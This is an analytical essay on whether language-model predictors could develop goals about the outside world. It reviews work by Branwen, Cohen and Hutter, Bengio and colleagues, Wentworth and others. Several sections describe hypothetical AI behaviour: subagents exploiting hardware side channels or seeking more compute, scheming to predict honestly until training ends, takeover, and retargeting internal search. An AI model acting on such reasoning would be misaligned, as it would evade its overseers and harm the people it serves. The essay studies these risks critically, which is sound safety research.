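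Part of Branwen's case is economic. A tool needs a person to carry out its advice, and people are slow. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each high-frequency trading decision, better software can at most double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human players contributed a good deal until around 2007, when their mistakes, including misclicks, began to decide more and more games. YouTube reported its largest single improvement in two years when it switched from predicting the next video to a reinforcement learning method that accounts for where its recommendations lead users. Companies therefore have reasons to replace predictors with agents, but none of this gives a predictor itself a reason to act.

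The other part of the case, about intelligence, bears more directly on what a predictor would do. Branwen argues that agents will be better even at prediction, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, to the nearest degree, between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It needs on the order of a thousand tests if the temperatures are random, but only about ten if it picks each temperature itself, because it can halve the remaining range every time. An agent can also choose not to act, which makes it a tool. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps.

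Branwen sorts the useful choices into levels, which form a kind of ladder:

| Level | What the system chooses | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Which parts of the input to attend to, how long to keep computing | The answer to one question |
| Training | Which examples to study, how far to adjust the weights | The finished network |
| Data | Which new examples to request | What there is to learn from |
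| Design | How many layers to use, how to connect them | The next network |
| Environment | Which experiment to run, which move to make | The outside world |

Branwen's first claim about this ladder is that "no hard Cartesian boundary" separates an algorithm from its environment. Only layers lie between the algorithm's core and the farthest part of the world, and the more layers the algorithm can model and control, the more it can do. Even Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts, because drivers follow its directions.

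The second claim is that the same learning algorithms work at every level. Reinforcement learning can teach a network where to look in a picture, which examples to study, or how to play Go. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

The lower levels give little cause for concern, though. A program that searches for a good network design tries a number of layers, gets a score, and tries another number. Even if it becomes very good at this, it isn't acting on the world in the sense that matters for safety. Requests for data can have wider effects, because a person or another system has to collect the requested data.

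The levels share a method of learning but not a learner, and engineers usually give each level its own options and reward. A network that has learned where to direct its attention hasn't thereby learned to run experiments, even if the same algorithm could have taught it both. A predictor that trains on a fixed collection of text can't learn to ask for more, because asking would never get it any. The ladder therefore gives developers a good reason to build systems that work at the higher levels, for example by connecting a language model to a search engine. It doesn't show that a predictor at the lowest level would begin to work at the higher ones by itself.

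One of Branwen's examples shows accuracy creating a demand for resources. Some networks can vary how long they work on a problem. If engineers train such a network only to reduce its errors, it will spend as long as it can on every problem, so they add a penalty for each extra step. The network's demand stays within the options it already has.

### Making the world easier to predict

A predictor might also interfere with what it predicts. Branwen credits Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with the point that an oracle could simplify or control the world to make questions about it easier to answer. It could also give answers that steer its users toward easy questions.

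Control over events can lower a predictor's expected loss even when it already predicts as well as the evidence allows and extra computing power would no longer help. Suppose a predictor has to say which of 16 bands tomorrow's electricity demand in a town will fall into, and all 16 are equally likely. If the outcome is truly random, no computer can get the expected log loss below log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A curfew that left only two equally likely bands would lower that minimum to 1 bit.

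A predictor that wants low loss would have this motive, but one that takes its questions as given would not. The motive also requires the oracle to be an agent. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that an oracle could be a rational agent that can act only by answering questions, or a tool that isn't an agent. Bostrom's worry applies to the agent. A tool with the same information might produce the same forecast of electricity demand with no motive to bring about a curfew.

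### A learner that gains by improving itself

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, sets out a plan for building AI systems that run on curiosity, and includes the most explicit version of the outward pressure. Csaky defines curiosity as progress in learning to predict. After each update, the system takes a recent stretch of experience and compares how well its older and newer versions predict it:

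reward = loss of the older version − loss of the newer version

If an update reduces the system's loss from 3 bits to 2, its reward is 1. It gets no reward for watching a blank wall, which it already predicts perfectly, or a series of fair coin flips, which no amount of learning would help it predict. A curious system of this kind would therefore gain little from Bostrom's simplified world, where it would soon have nothing left to learn.

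Csaky argues that if sensing, memory, computing power or the ability to act limits learning, the system should prefer to relax whichever limit most improves its future progress, after accounting for the resources this takes. For example, a blurry camera would give it a reason to get a sharper one. The full objective adds up rewards over time and subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering, so the system should keep improving its equipment until the penalties outweigh the gains. Csaky treats this as a hypothesis to test by experiment, and says it would count against the hypothesis if a system never accepted a penalty for an improvement that would clearly help, or kept making improvements however large the penalty.

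The pressure follows quite directly from the setup, but Csaky builds the important conditions into that setup. The system can act, some of its actions change its own sensors and computing capacity, and its reward extends far into the future. Csaky contrasts these conditions with training on internet text, which has only a weak connection to action. If the hypothesis holds up, it will show what a predictor with those features would do, but not that learning to predict text produces them.

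### Brains also learn by predicting

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares language models to human brains. According to a theory called *predictive coding*, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong, much as gradient descent adjusts a language model's weights. A brain that has to predict what a tiger will do learns about tigers. If this theory is right, people who doubt that a mere predictor could want anything have to explain why humans do.

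Alexander argues that the way a system learned doesn't dictate what its thoughts are about. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can use a brain that evolved to promote reproduction to choose celibacy. On this account, prediction helped build the person's ability to do arithmetic, but someone adding numbers is only thinking about steps such as carrying the one. Alexander was answering people who say that AI doesn't really think, not making a claim about what AI would want.

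The comparison suggests that a system can learn largely by predicting and still have goals about the world, which is a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky and Branwen need. Most human goals don't look like a goal of accurate prediction that has turned outward, since hardly anyone eats or falls in love in order to predict their sensations better. Weather forecasters are a closer match, because they want accurate predictions and their profession has put satellites into orbit to get them. But they knew from childhood that they could move things around, whereas the attention director in step 5 would have to find that out.

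Processes other than prediction also shaped the brain. Alexander describes evolution as the outer process that shaped it, and predictive coding as the most powerful of the learning algorithms evolution supplied. Hunger, pain and pleasure also shape what people do, and they could account for most human goals about the world even if prediction contributed nothing. A base model has nothing comparable, because log loss is the only signal that has adjusted its weights.

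## The case that such a goal would stay inside the computation

The attention director in the five-step argument has only ever chosen what to attend to and think about. Cohen and Hutter, whose reply appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, argue that it would have no good reason to believe those choices affect anything outside the computation. It could know a great deal about the Earth without believing that it can change anything there.

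Their paper is about *imitation learners*, which are predictors that learn from records of human behavior to do what a person would do. A base language model is roughly an imitation learner, since people wrote most of its training text.

### Imitating people who never took over

Before they discuss subagents, Cohen and Hutter give a simpler argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, so a good imitator wouldn't do it.

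Vasco Grilo shared a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. A commenter, Matthew, objected that nobody has taken over because nobody has been able to, so the fact that nobody has is little evidence of what people would do if they could. He agreed that imitation learning is probably safe, but only because imitators are unlikely to become enormously powerful.

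Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they could threaten anyone, and that somebody who received $10 million wouldn't take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. Matthew would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted the $10 trillion without broad consent from others, assuming they could get and keep it.

Matthew is right that we can't tell a lack of ability from a lack of desire by looking at history. The simple argument also assumes that the system imitates people well, while in the five-step argument, something inside the system would stop imitating them once it found a better way to achieve accuracy. The commenters on Grilo's post didn't discuss Cohen and Hutter's answer to that.

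### Two models of one choice

Suppose a predictor is continuing a letter, and a subagent inside it must decide whether to use the next bit of computation on the date at the top or on the recipient's name. The subagent needs some idea of what each option would lead to, and Cohen and Hutter describe two action models it might use.

In *Model N*, the choice sets a variable in the running computation. Attending to the date changes the later calculations, which changes how accurate the prediction is likely to be. The model doesn't cover anything that happens after the computation finishes.

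In *Model M*, the choice changes the physical state of a particular computer on Earth. The effects can continue after the prediction is complete and travel through *side channels*, which are unintended ways for a computation to affect its surroundings, such as heat or radio noise.

The argument then runs as follows, slightly reworded:

1. A subagent that pursues a goal must have beliefs about the consequences of its actions.
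2. If two models of those consequences both fit its experience, and one is much simpler, it is unlikely to take the more complex one seriously. This is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.
3. Model N and Model M both fit everything the subagent has experienced.
4. Model N is much simpler.
5. So the subagent won't understand its actions to affect the outside world.

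Cohen and Hutter don't defend the first two steps in detail, because they consider them common knowledge. They devote nearly all their effort to the third and fourth.

A subagent that uses Model N may know about the letter's recipient, the postal service and the data center that houses its own computer, and it needs such knowledge to judge what is worth attending to. It can know about these things without thinking that it affects them, just as someone doing a crossword can know a lot about rivers without thinking that writing "Danube" affects the river.

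### Why experience doesn't favor Model M

Engineers build computers so that the physical machine follows the program. The subagent's choices therefore have no visible effect outside the program until the prediction comes out. The two models imply the same observations, so more training of the same kind would never give the subagent a reason to switch from N to M.

Hardware sometimes leaks, so a subagent might find a side channel and use it. Cohen and Hutter reply that before it first uses one, the subagent is very unlikely to have seen a leak by accident, because engineers work hard to make computers reliable under normal activity. And if it doesn't think its actions reach the outside world, it has no reason to look for a leak.

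This reply deals with deliberate use of a side channel, but a system could also find one by accident and keep using it because it works. For example, a search program's heavy memory use might sometimes make the operating system shut down other programs, which frees memory for a longer search. Training that rewards good searches would reinforce the heavy memory use, even though nothing in the search program represents the other programs. An ordinary language model has much less room for such accidents, because its forward pass has a fixed number of steps and extra memory wouldn't improve the prediction.

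Model N is also enough for the subagent. Its goal is an accurate prediction now, so anything that happens after the prediction is irrelevant to it. Cohen and Hutter add that the subagent exists only because it is useful to the predictor, and that modeling later events would waste effort that could go into the prediction.

They use the same point against the five-step argument's claim about "most goals". However, a short horizon isn't enough on its own. A subagent that cared only about the present prediction but used Model M might still look for a way to get more computing power before the prediction was due. If it used Model N, it wouldn't consider doing so.

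### Knowing about the Earth and acting on it

The main objection is that Model M might require nothing extra from the subagent. A good predictor of humans needs a detailed model of the Earth, which contains the computer that runs the predictor. The network would then already represent the effects of the subagent's actions.

Cohen and Hutter's first answer concerns *counterfactual actions*, which the subagent considers but doesn't take. Suppose it attends to the date. A complete description of the Earth would include that choice and its consequences, but not what would have happened if the subagent had attended to the name. The subagent needs to know both outcomes to compare the options. Model M therefore has to perform what they call "surgery" on its description of the Earth: find one computer, replace its state with the state it would have had, and work out what happens next. Model N doesn't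 need surgery because the attention choice is already a variable that the subagent can set to either value.

Cohen and Hutter's second answer is that the world has no inputs or outputs, while any model used for choosing actions must take in actions and output predicted observations. The physics in a world-model describes how one state leads to the next, but not which part of the state counts as "my action" or "what I observe". In the same way, a driver couldn't work out which car is theirs from a perfect simulation of a city's traffic alone. Somebody has to add that link, and they say that adding it is "always a source of complexity".

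They expect some readers to object that this repeats the mistake of believing in a real Cartesian boundary between agent and world. They answer that it follows from what it means to choose. To evaluate actions, an agent needs a function from actions to results, and a function has inputs and outputs whatever the agent believes about its place in nature.

The first answer seems weaker to me than the second, because a model that predicts people who repair computers has to know what a machine would do if its memory held different values. It therefore already needs to handle counterfactuals about computers in general.

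The predictor lacks the link between the subagent's own options and one particular computer. The second answer is about this link.

The second answer shows that specifying the link takes information, but Model N needs a link too, so the comparison depends on how much more information Model M's link requires. That link has to identify one machine and specify which of its physical states correspond to which attention choices. Identifying one computer out of a billion takes about 30 bits, because 2^30 is roughly a billion, and specifying the correspondence would add to that.

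Thirty bits is tiny next to a model of the Earth, which might take up billions of numbers. But an ideal reasoner that applies Occam's razor in its standard mathematical form halves a model's initial probability for every extra bit in its description. Model M would start at odds of a billion to one against and stay there, because both models fit the evidence equally well.

### A subagent need not outlive its computation

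Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network might behave well in training so that it could pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that this plan makes sense only if the subagent believes it lives in a world that will still exist after the next change to the weights.

People take a lasting world for granted because their survival depends on it. A subagent inside a forward pass has no such need and can treat its environment as something that begins when the input arrives and ends when the output is ready. Information flows from the outside world into the network, but the subagent never observes any flowing back, so it observes nothing that contradicts this view.

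The plan also requires a *theory of identity*, a belief about what the subagent is. If a network runs the same subagent on a million texts, the subagent might be one of those runs, all of them together, the weights that produce them, or the chip. Knowing all of physics wouldn't settle which. Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent can act effectively without an answer, as long as it knows what its possible actions lead to, and that current planning algorithms seem to do this. Anyone who predicts that a subagent will protect its future self therefore has to explain why training would produce the theory of identity this requires.

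In the example of the faster processor, only an optimizer that counted later questions had a reason to get one. A subagent that believes its world ends with the current output has no such reason, even if it would care about later questions if it knew of them.

Still, the argument shows only that a subagent doesn't have to see itself as lasting. A network that predicts people has to represent characters who do see themselves that way, and the argument doesn't rule out that a subagent would come to see itself the same way.

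### Consistent preferences that leave the world out

Another argument is that any sufficiently capable system will end up with goals about the world, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose a collector prefers a red stamp to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps, the collector has the original stamp and three fewer pennies. An agent whose preferences satisfy a standard set of consistency conditions is called *coherent*, and its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function.

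But coherence barely constrains what the utility function rates. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any behavior is compatible with coherence, because an agent could have a utility function that ranks its actual history above every other. Coherence therefore doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

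Nordby applies this to predictors in *One path to coherence conditionalization*. An ideal predictor can continue a story in which someone makes a fortune and another in which someone loses one, so it would be wrong to say it prefers either. Its utility function covers only its own outputs, given its inputs. After "The forecast for tomorrow is", for instance, the function might assign a higher value to giving "rain" a probability of 0.8 than to giving it 0.99. Such a system is fully coherent and has no preference about the weather.

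Real predictors might start out with slightly inconsistent preferences, and something might then push them toward consistency. Nordby argues that the simplest way to resolve a conflict is usually to turn it into a rule about what to output in which context. A predictor already consists largely of such rules, and a new preference about the world would conflict with many of them. Humans would struggle to resolve conflicts this way because so many of their preferences concern the world. The argument assumes that whatever makes the predictor more consistent also favors simple changes. Nordby doesn't claim that training naturally produces the ideal predictor.

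In *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, Nordby says that for predictive systems "the action is the goal", meaning that giving the right probabilities isn't a step toward anything else. Nordby also knows of no pure predictor that visibly acts to make its future predictions more accurate. One would expect this if these systems have no goals, but also if they contain subagents that use Model N.

The defense from coherence shows only that a capable predictor *could* have no goals about the world. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A force toward goal-directed behavior is compatible with Nordby's ideal predictor, but it would make that predictor less likely to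 arise.

Nordby identifies competition as one such force. A predictor with no goals about resources does nothing to keep them, so agents that do have such goals will tend to end up controlling more of the environment. This selection could favor certain programs that are built around the predictor and act as agents, while the predictor itself remains unchanged.

### When a forecast makes itself true

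Nordby acknowledges another gap in the coherence defense. Some predictions influence what they predict, and in those cases more than one answer can be right.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a newer defense of predictors that Cohen co-wrote, gives a simple example. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that lies between ¼ and ¾. Every announcement in this range is perfectly accurate.

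A predictor could use this freedom to steer the number. If it announces ¾ whenever the number is below 5 and ¼ whenever it is above, the number will drift toward 5 and stay nearby, and every forecast will be calibrated. A predictor whose goal is low log loss would also prefer announcing ¾, which gives an expected loss of 0.81 bits per step, to announcing ½, which gives 1 bit.

Nordby defines the ideal predictor as having no preference among the answers that fit. Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical condition called *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, if two possible futures are mirror images and equally likely beforehand, the predictor must treat them as mirror images too. In the example, the probabilities it announces for "up" at 3 and at −3 must add up to 1. The predictor that steers toward 5 breaks this rule because it announces ¾ in both places.

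Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that steers toward zero satisfies the condition. It outputs ¼ at 3 and ¾ at −3. The condition therefore excludes only some kinds of steering, and a predictor could satisfy it while still making most of its forecasts easier.

### Does Occam's razor apply to trained networks?

Even for an ideal reasoner, how much simpler Model N has to be before the attempt stops being worthwhile depends on the horizon. In the processor example with 100 later questions, the attempt was worthwhile if its chance of success exceeded about 14%. Suppose it succeeds if Model M is true and fails if Model N is. If M takes two more bits to describe than N, an ideal reasoner gives M a probability of 1 in 5, so the attempt is worthwhile. With three more bits, the probability falls to 1 in 9, which is too low.

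With a million later questions, the gap has to be 17 bits. A gap of 30 bits would be too small at around 15 billion questions, and a popular chatbot makes that many next-token predictions in a short time. Model N's simplicity therefore gives the most protection when the horizon is short. A subagent with an extremely long horizon might act on Model M even while considering it very unlikely.

A trained network may not reason in this way. Gradient descent finds weights that predict well and that it can reach by small steps from where training began. Nobody has shown that these weights always correspond to the shortest description. If a network already has a large, heavily used model of computers, training might reuse part of that model more easily than it could build a separate model of the network's own processing.

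The more ordinary possibility is that the network has no explicit action model, only learned habits about where to direct its attention. Cohen and Hutter allow for this when they say the subagent's beliefs needn't be in a dedicated part of the network. Such habits would amount to Model N by default, because training on fixed text has never adjusted them in response to anything outside the computation. This is a good reason, independent of Occam's razor, to expect an ordinary forward pass to stay within its usual options.

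### What text about AI might change

Modern language models are trained on many descriptions of language models, which explain how attention works, what data centers contain and how attackers exploit hardware. A network that has learned this doesn't need to invent the idea of a computer whose program chooses what to attend to. It could also identify its own machine by a short description, such as "the computer running the model that is predicting this text", instead of singling it out from a billion others. Both would make Model M simpler to specify.

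An article may explain what happens to a network when somebody changes its attention pattern, but a subagent would still have to infer that the variable it is about to set belongs to a network of that kind. It would have to infer this from the resemblance between its own situation and the one in the article. A very capable network might manage that, but Cohen and Hutter offer no experiment on the question, and their argument about identity suggests that the network could predict perfectly well without making the inference.

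Cohen and Hutter discuss stories about AI in reply to a scenario of Branwen's, in which a predictor starts treating its own recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story. They think this is unlikely to happen by default, though somebody could arrange it, as with ChaosGPT, a 2023 project that instructed an AI agent to destroy humanity. Even then, they argue, the predictor would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. Their reply limits what the character in the story can do, but it doesn't address what a subagent might learn about its own hardware from the same text.

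### A bound that doesn't depend on the subagent's beliefs

Bengio and colleagues offer a defense that would hold even if some subagents used Model M. They group possible predictors by how far they fall short of ideal predictions, and ask what share of each group is dangerous. They then prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion. These numbers are only illustrative, since the paper doesn't estimate either quantity for a real system.

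According to the paper, R should be very small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The predictor it describes also checks proposed outputs for danger, so a harmful plan would succeed only if the predictor consistently underestimated the danger. The paper also gives a reason to expect C to be modest, which is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its outputs. The dangerous share could therefore increase only through an accidental correlation with something that training does respond to.

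Bengio and colleagues say that the same reasoning covers errors caused by an inner optimizer, but this is the least convincing part of their argument. Many separate errors are unlikely to line up by chance, but an inner optimizer is a single cause that could produce all of them. They concede in the appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if a predictor can vary widely in the directions that produce harmful errors without much change in its training score. The bound therefore relies on the unproven assumption that inner optimizers with outward goals are rare among accurate predictors.

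### When a system sees its outputs take effect

Cohen and Hutter's third step requires that the subagent's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation. This is true during training on fixed text, where the next token comes from the data regardless of what the model predicted. It is no longer true once people use the model. Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, a chatbot's answer influences what the user types next, and an agent that runs a command gets the result back.

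Model N then no longer fits everything the subagent can observe. But the subagent wouldn't have to jump straight to Model M, because there are many models in between. One adds only that outputs come back as inputs. Another adds that text in a certain format changes files, and a third that some of those files control a payment system. Each is a small extension that explains new evidence. A system could learn to affect a company's servers this way without ever modeling itself as a computer on Earth. The large gap in complexity between N and M is therefore less reassuring for agents than for pure predictors.

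A model that can see the effects of its outputs may still have no use for that information. If its weights are fixed, it loses the evidence when the conversation ends, and a subagent whose goal covers only the current token gains nothing from knowing what happens afterward. If developers train a model on the long-term results of its actions, they remove both protections.

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion accordingly. They contrast imitation learners with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, whose spread they want regulators to restrict. In separate work on language models as reinforcement learning agents, Cohen and colleagues find that a penalty for straying from a predictive base model can't be relied on to control an advanced agent, at least when the base model is a Bayesian predictor. An argument that the base model is safe therefore doesn't show that an agent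 built from it is safe.

Bengio and colleagues draw the boundary in nearly the same place. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may not use the results of deploying it to adjust it or to choose between saved versions, but they may record those results as data for a later predictor. The predictor may use searches and other tools, provided that this only improves the current answer and doesn't train the predictor to steer. They write that training it on its own interactions and their later effects "leaves the setting analyzed here".

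## The case that the machinery is reused for other goals

Cohen and Hutter claim that whatever directs attention inside a predictor only ever aims at an accurate prediction now. Some researchers think this would settle very little even if true, because later training or new software could use the network's ability to plan for another goal. The predictor's original goal wouldn't need to expand or become a goal about the world, because it would no longer matter.

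### An ability that comes with imitation

In January 2023, Yudkowsky wrote a short post on Twitter that applied the older point about oracles to systems that imitate people. If you can simulate a human doing math or planning, the post argued, then "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Means-end reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a given end. Cohen and Hutter cite the post as the source of what they call the *Rational Subroutine Argument*, which runs roughly as follows:

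1. If an imitator can simulate humans doing means-end reasoning, it contains the ability to do means-end reasoning.
2. The part with this ability will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, so it will do that.

The cited passage from Yudkowsky covers only the first step, which is easy to accept. For example, a network might be predicting the emails of an office manager who is arranging a move. The lease ends on the 30th, the movers need two weeks' notice, and the new building has no internet connection yet. To predict her next email well, the network has to work out what she would deal with first, which takes much the same reasoning as arranging the move. Shortcuts may be enough in easy cases, but researchers have found some planning inside trained predictors.

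Cohen and Hutter reject the second step, partly because it confuses human planning, which they call "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", with planning that would use every resource within reach. The office manager, for example, books a van without considering seizing the building. Cohen and Hutter see no reason why simulating the more extreme kind of planning would help to predict events on Earth.

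Cohen and Hutter make a similar point in reply to the researcher David Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn to pursue a task optimally because "do this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". They argue that a system clever enough to take over the world could tell the two apart, since no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense.

This holds for a predictor of people. Internet text also contains code optimized by other software and games between chess programs, and predicting those well requires better planning than humans can do. But that planning is limited to narrow subjects such as chess, where the possible actions don't include taking over anything.

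### A plan that nobody carries out

Cohen and Hutter call their other objection more basic. A planning routine can't start until something supplies its inputs:

plan = planner(goal, available actions, effects of those actions)

In their example, the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The routine returns a list of keystrokes without executing them, so it sends no emails, spends no money and makes no computers. Inside an imitator, the list is only an intermediate result that helps predict what a person would type.

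They do describe a case in which finishing the plan would carry it out. If the available actions were writing particular values into the memory of the computer running the imitator, returning the plan would put those values into memory, with whatever physical effects that had. But imitation doesn't require the network to run its planner on those inputs, because the people it imitates act by typing and talking. To plan this way, the network would also need the kind of action model that Cohen and Hutter call Model M.

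Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario in which another part of the network gives the planner a goal of its own and predicts honestly until training ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would have almost nothing to do during training. Its only useful contribution would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people, which requires no computation. Gradient descent would therefore tend to replace it with a constant or use its weights for something that improves the predictions. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built, and the argument takes more work if the same weights both imitate and scheme.

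Their reply seems convincing for a bare predictor, to the extent that nothing else supplies the missing pieces. But it also amounts to a list of what someone would have to add to turn a predictor into an agent, and AI companies routinely add all of it.

| What planning needs | When the network predicts the office manager | When the network runs as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Hers, inferred from the emails | A user's instruction, or whatever training rewarded |
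| Available actions | What she could do, such as call the movers | Commands that the surrounding software accepts |
| A model of effects | How movers and landlords usually respond | The same knowledge, plus the results of each command |
| A way to carry out the plan | None | Software that runs the commands |

Carrying out the plan takes the smallest change. If the network predicts that the manager's next email will read "Please confirm the 28th", it has already written the email. A separate program can send whatever the network writes, with no change to the network's weights. The prompt can list the available actions.

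A prompt can also supply a goal by describing a character who has it. The network then plans for that character as it did for the office manager. Cohen and Hutter's point about human planning still applies. A good imitator will plan as a person would, which offers some protection. Reinforcement learning can remove this protection because it rewards plans that work, including those no person would have thought of.

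The model of effects is the input that a predictor is most likely to have already. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent needs one too if it can reliably achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps. They show how to recover the probabilities in the agent's environment from its choices alone. For instance, an experimenter could have the agent press a button 100 times and let it succeed either by seeing a green light at most 30 times or by seeing it more than 30 times. The agent's first move shows which option it is pursuing. The experimenter can estimate how often the button turns on the light by varying the threshold and noting where the agent switches options. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and its goals become longer. An agent that pursues only goals one step away doesn't need such a model.

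The theorem shows that a competent agent must have a world-model, but the converse doesn't follow. A weather simulation, for example, models the atmosphere in great detail and has no goals. A predictor's knowledge of the world therefore isn't evidence that it has goals about the world, though it does mean that anyone who adds a goal has less to build.

### Search that accepts any goal

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that capable networks will tend to learn a kind of planning that works for many goals. Planning that worked only for the goal a network had learned with would be difficult to reuse. Wentworth defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.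 Such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that it will plan for a different goal if given one.

One reason to expect reuse is that searching usually involves smaller searches. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle also looks for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco and Sacramento. It can use the same routine for all of them, as long as the routine accepts any pair of cities.

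Another reason is that the rules of thumb that speed up a search often depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a workout or a grocery trip. A planner can also generate such rules by temporarily ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, wherever it is, and that distance suggests which corridors to try first.

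According to Wentworth, training favors compact solutions. If a solution needs only some of a network's weights, the others can take almost any values, so there are more versions of that solution for training to find. A single routine that plans for every goal is more compact than a separate routine for each.

Ivan Vendrov, a commenter, had previously argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. He disputed the point about compactness, saying that standard training favors small weights, which aren't the same as a short description. He also thought that routines that call themselves suit networks with loops better than transformers, whose layers run once in a fixed order. He still moved substantially toward expecting inner search because of the post. The objection about loops is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can solve one subproblem in text and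 use the answer in the next.

Wentworth hoped to use retargetability to make AI safer. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that researchers find the search process inside a trained AI, find the AI's own concept of something like "what the user intends", and directly set that concept as the goal of the search. Wentworth acknowledges that an AI might contain neither, and that aiming a superintelligence at a slightly wrong target would be disastrous. Retargetability also makes reuse a danger, because if researchers could replace the goal of a search deliberately, further training might replace it by accident.

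In the comments, a critic objected that the fastest search methods are too specialized to reuse for other goals. The chess program Stockfish combines search with rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were changed to maximizing the largest number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run, but those rules and the program's table of solved endgames would be useless. Another commenter replied that an AI general enough to be a serious threat must have methods that carry over to many tasks. The critic answered that people are general too, but still vary enormously in how well they do different things.

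The Stockfish objection applies much better to some parts of a predictor than to others. The machinery that directs attention has served the same goal, accurate prediction, on every text the network has processed, so it could become as specialized as Stockfish. But the machinery for predicting what characters will do has to work with a new goal on almost every page. For example, the office manager wants to move, David wants the job, and a general in a history book wants to capture a bridge. A network that could plan only for office moves would have a high log loss on the other texts.

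If a predictor contains retargetable search, the search is more likely to be in the machinery that simulates planners than in the machinery that manages the network's own computation. This is an inference from the training data, and experiments could overturn it. But it suggests that the danger of reuse doesn't depend much on whether the predictor has a goal about its own computation.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

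If prediction already teaches a network to reason, later training should mostly redirect abilities that the base model has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on math problems. They compared base models with *thinking models*, which have had further training and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. For each pair, they built a hybrid:

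- They sorted sentences from the thinking model's reasoning into categories, according to the kind of step each sentence performs. Such steps include checking a result, going back to revise an approach and setting a subgoal.
- For each category, they found a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that makes the base model write that kind of sentence when they add it to the model's internal activity.
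- They had the base model solve new problems, and used the thinking model to decide when to add which vector. The base model's weights never changed.

The base model Qwen2.5-32B got 69.5% right on a set of grade-school word problems, a version trained with reinforcement learning got 97.2%, and the hybrid got 95.5%. On a harder set, the scores were 61.1%, 95.8% and 81.8%. Averaged over four models trained with reinforcement learning and three sets of problems, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one. It needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

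The choice of vector mattered. In two of the pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. When the researchers picked categories at random, this fell to between 20% and 28%. When they used random vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

The hybrid closed only about 8% of the gap on average for four thinking models trained by *distillation*, which means learning to copy a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changes when a model uses reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that they may not have found the right vectors for the distilled models.

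In the hybrid, the thinking model chose when to intervene, and the researchers trained the vectors on text it had written. The experiment therefore shows that the base model could perform the steps when steered with these vectors, but not that it could reason well by itself.

It also bears on goals about computation, because deciding when to check a result or start on a subproblem is a way of managing one's own thinking. The base model could perform these steps because people perform them when they write out solutions, and rewards for correct answers then taught the model to use them where they help. In this case, reward seems to have improved how the model manages its computation, and this did not require redirecting any of the base model's existing goals toward the world.

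Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1% of its attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. If training raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

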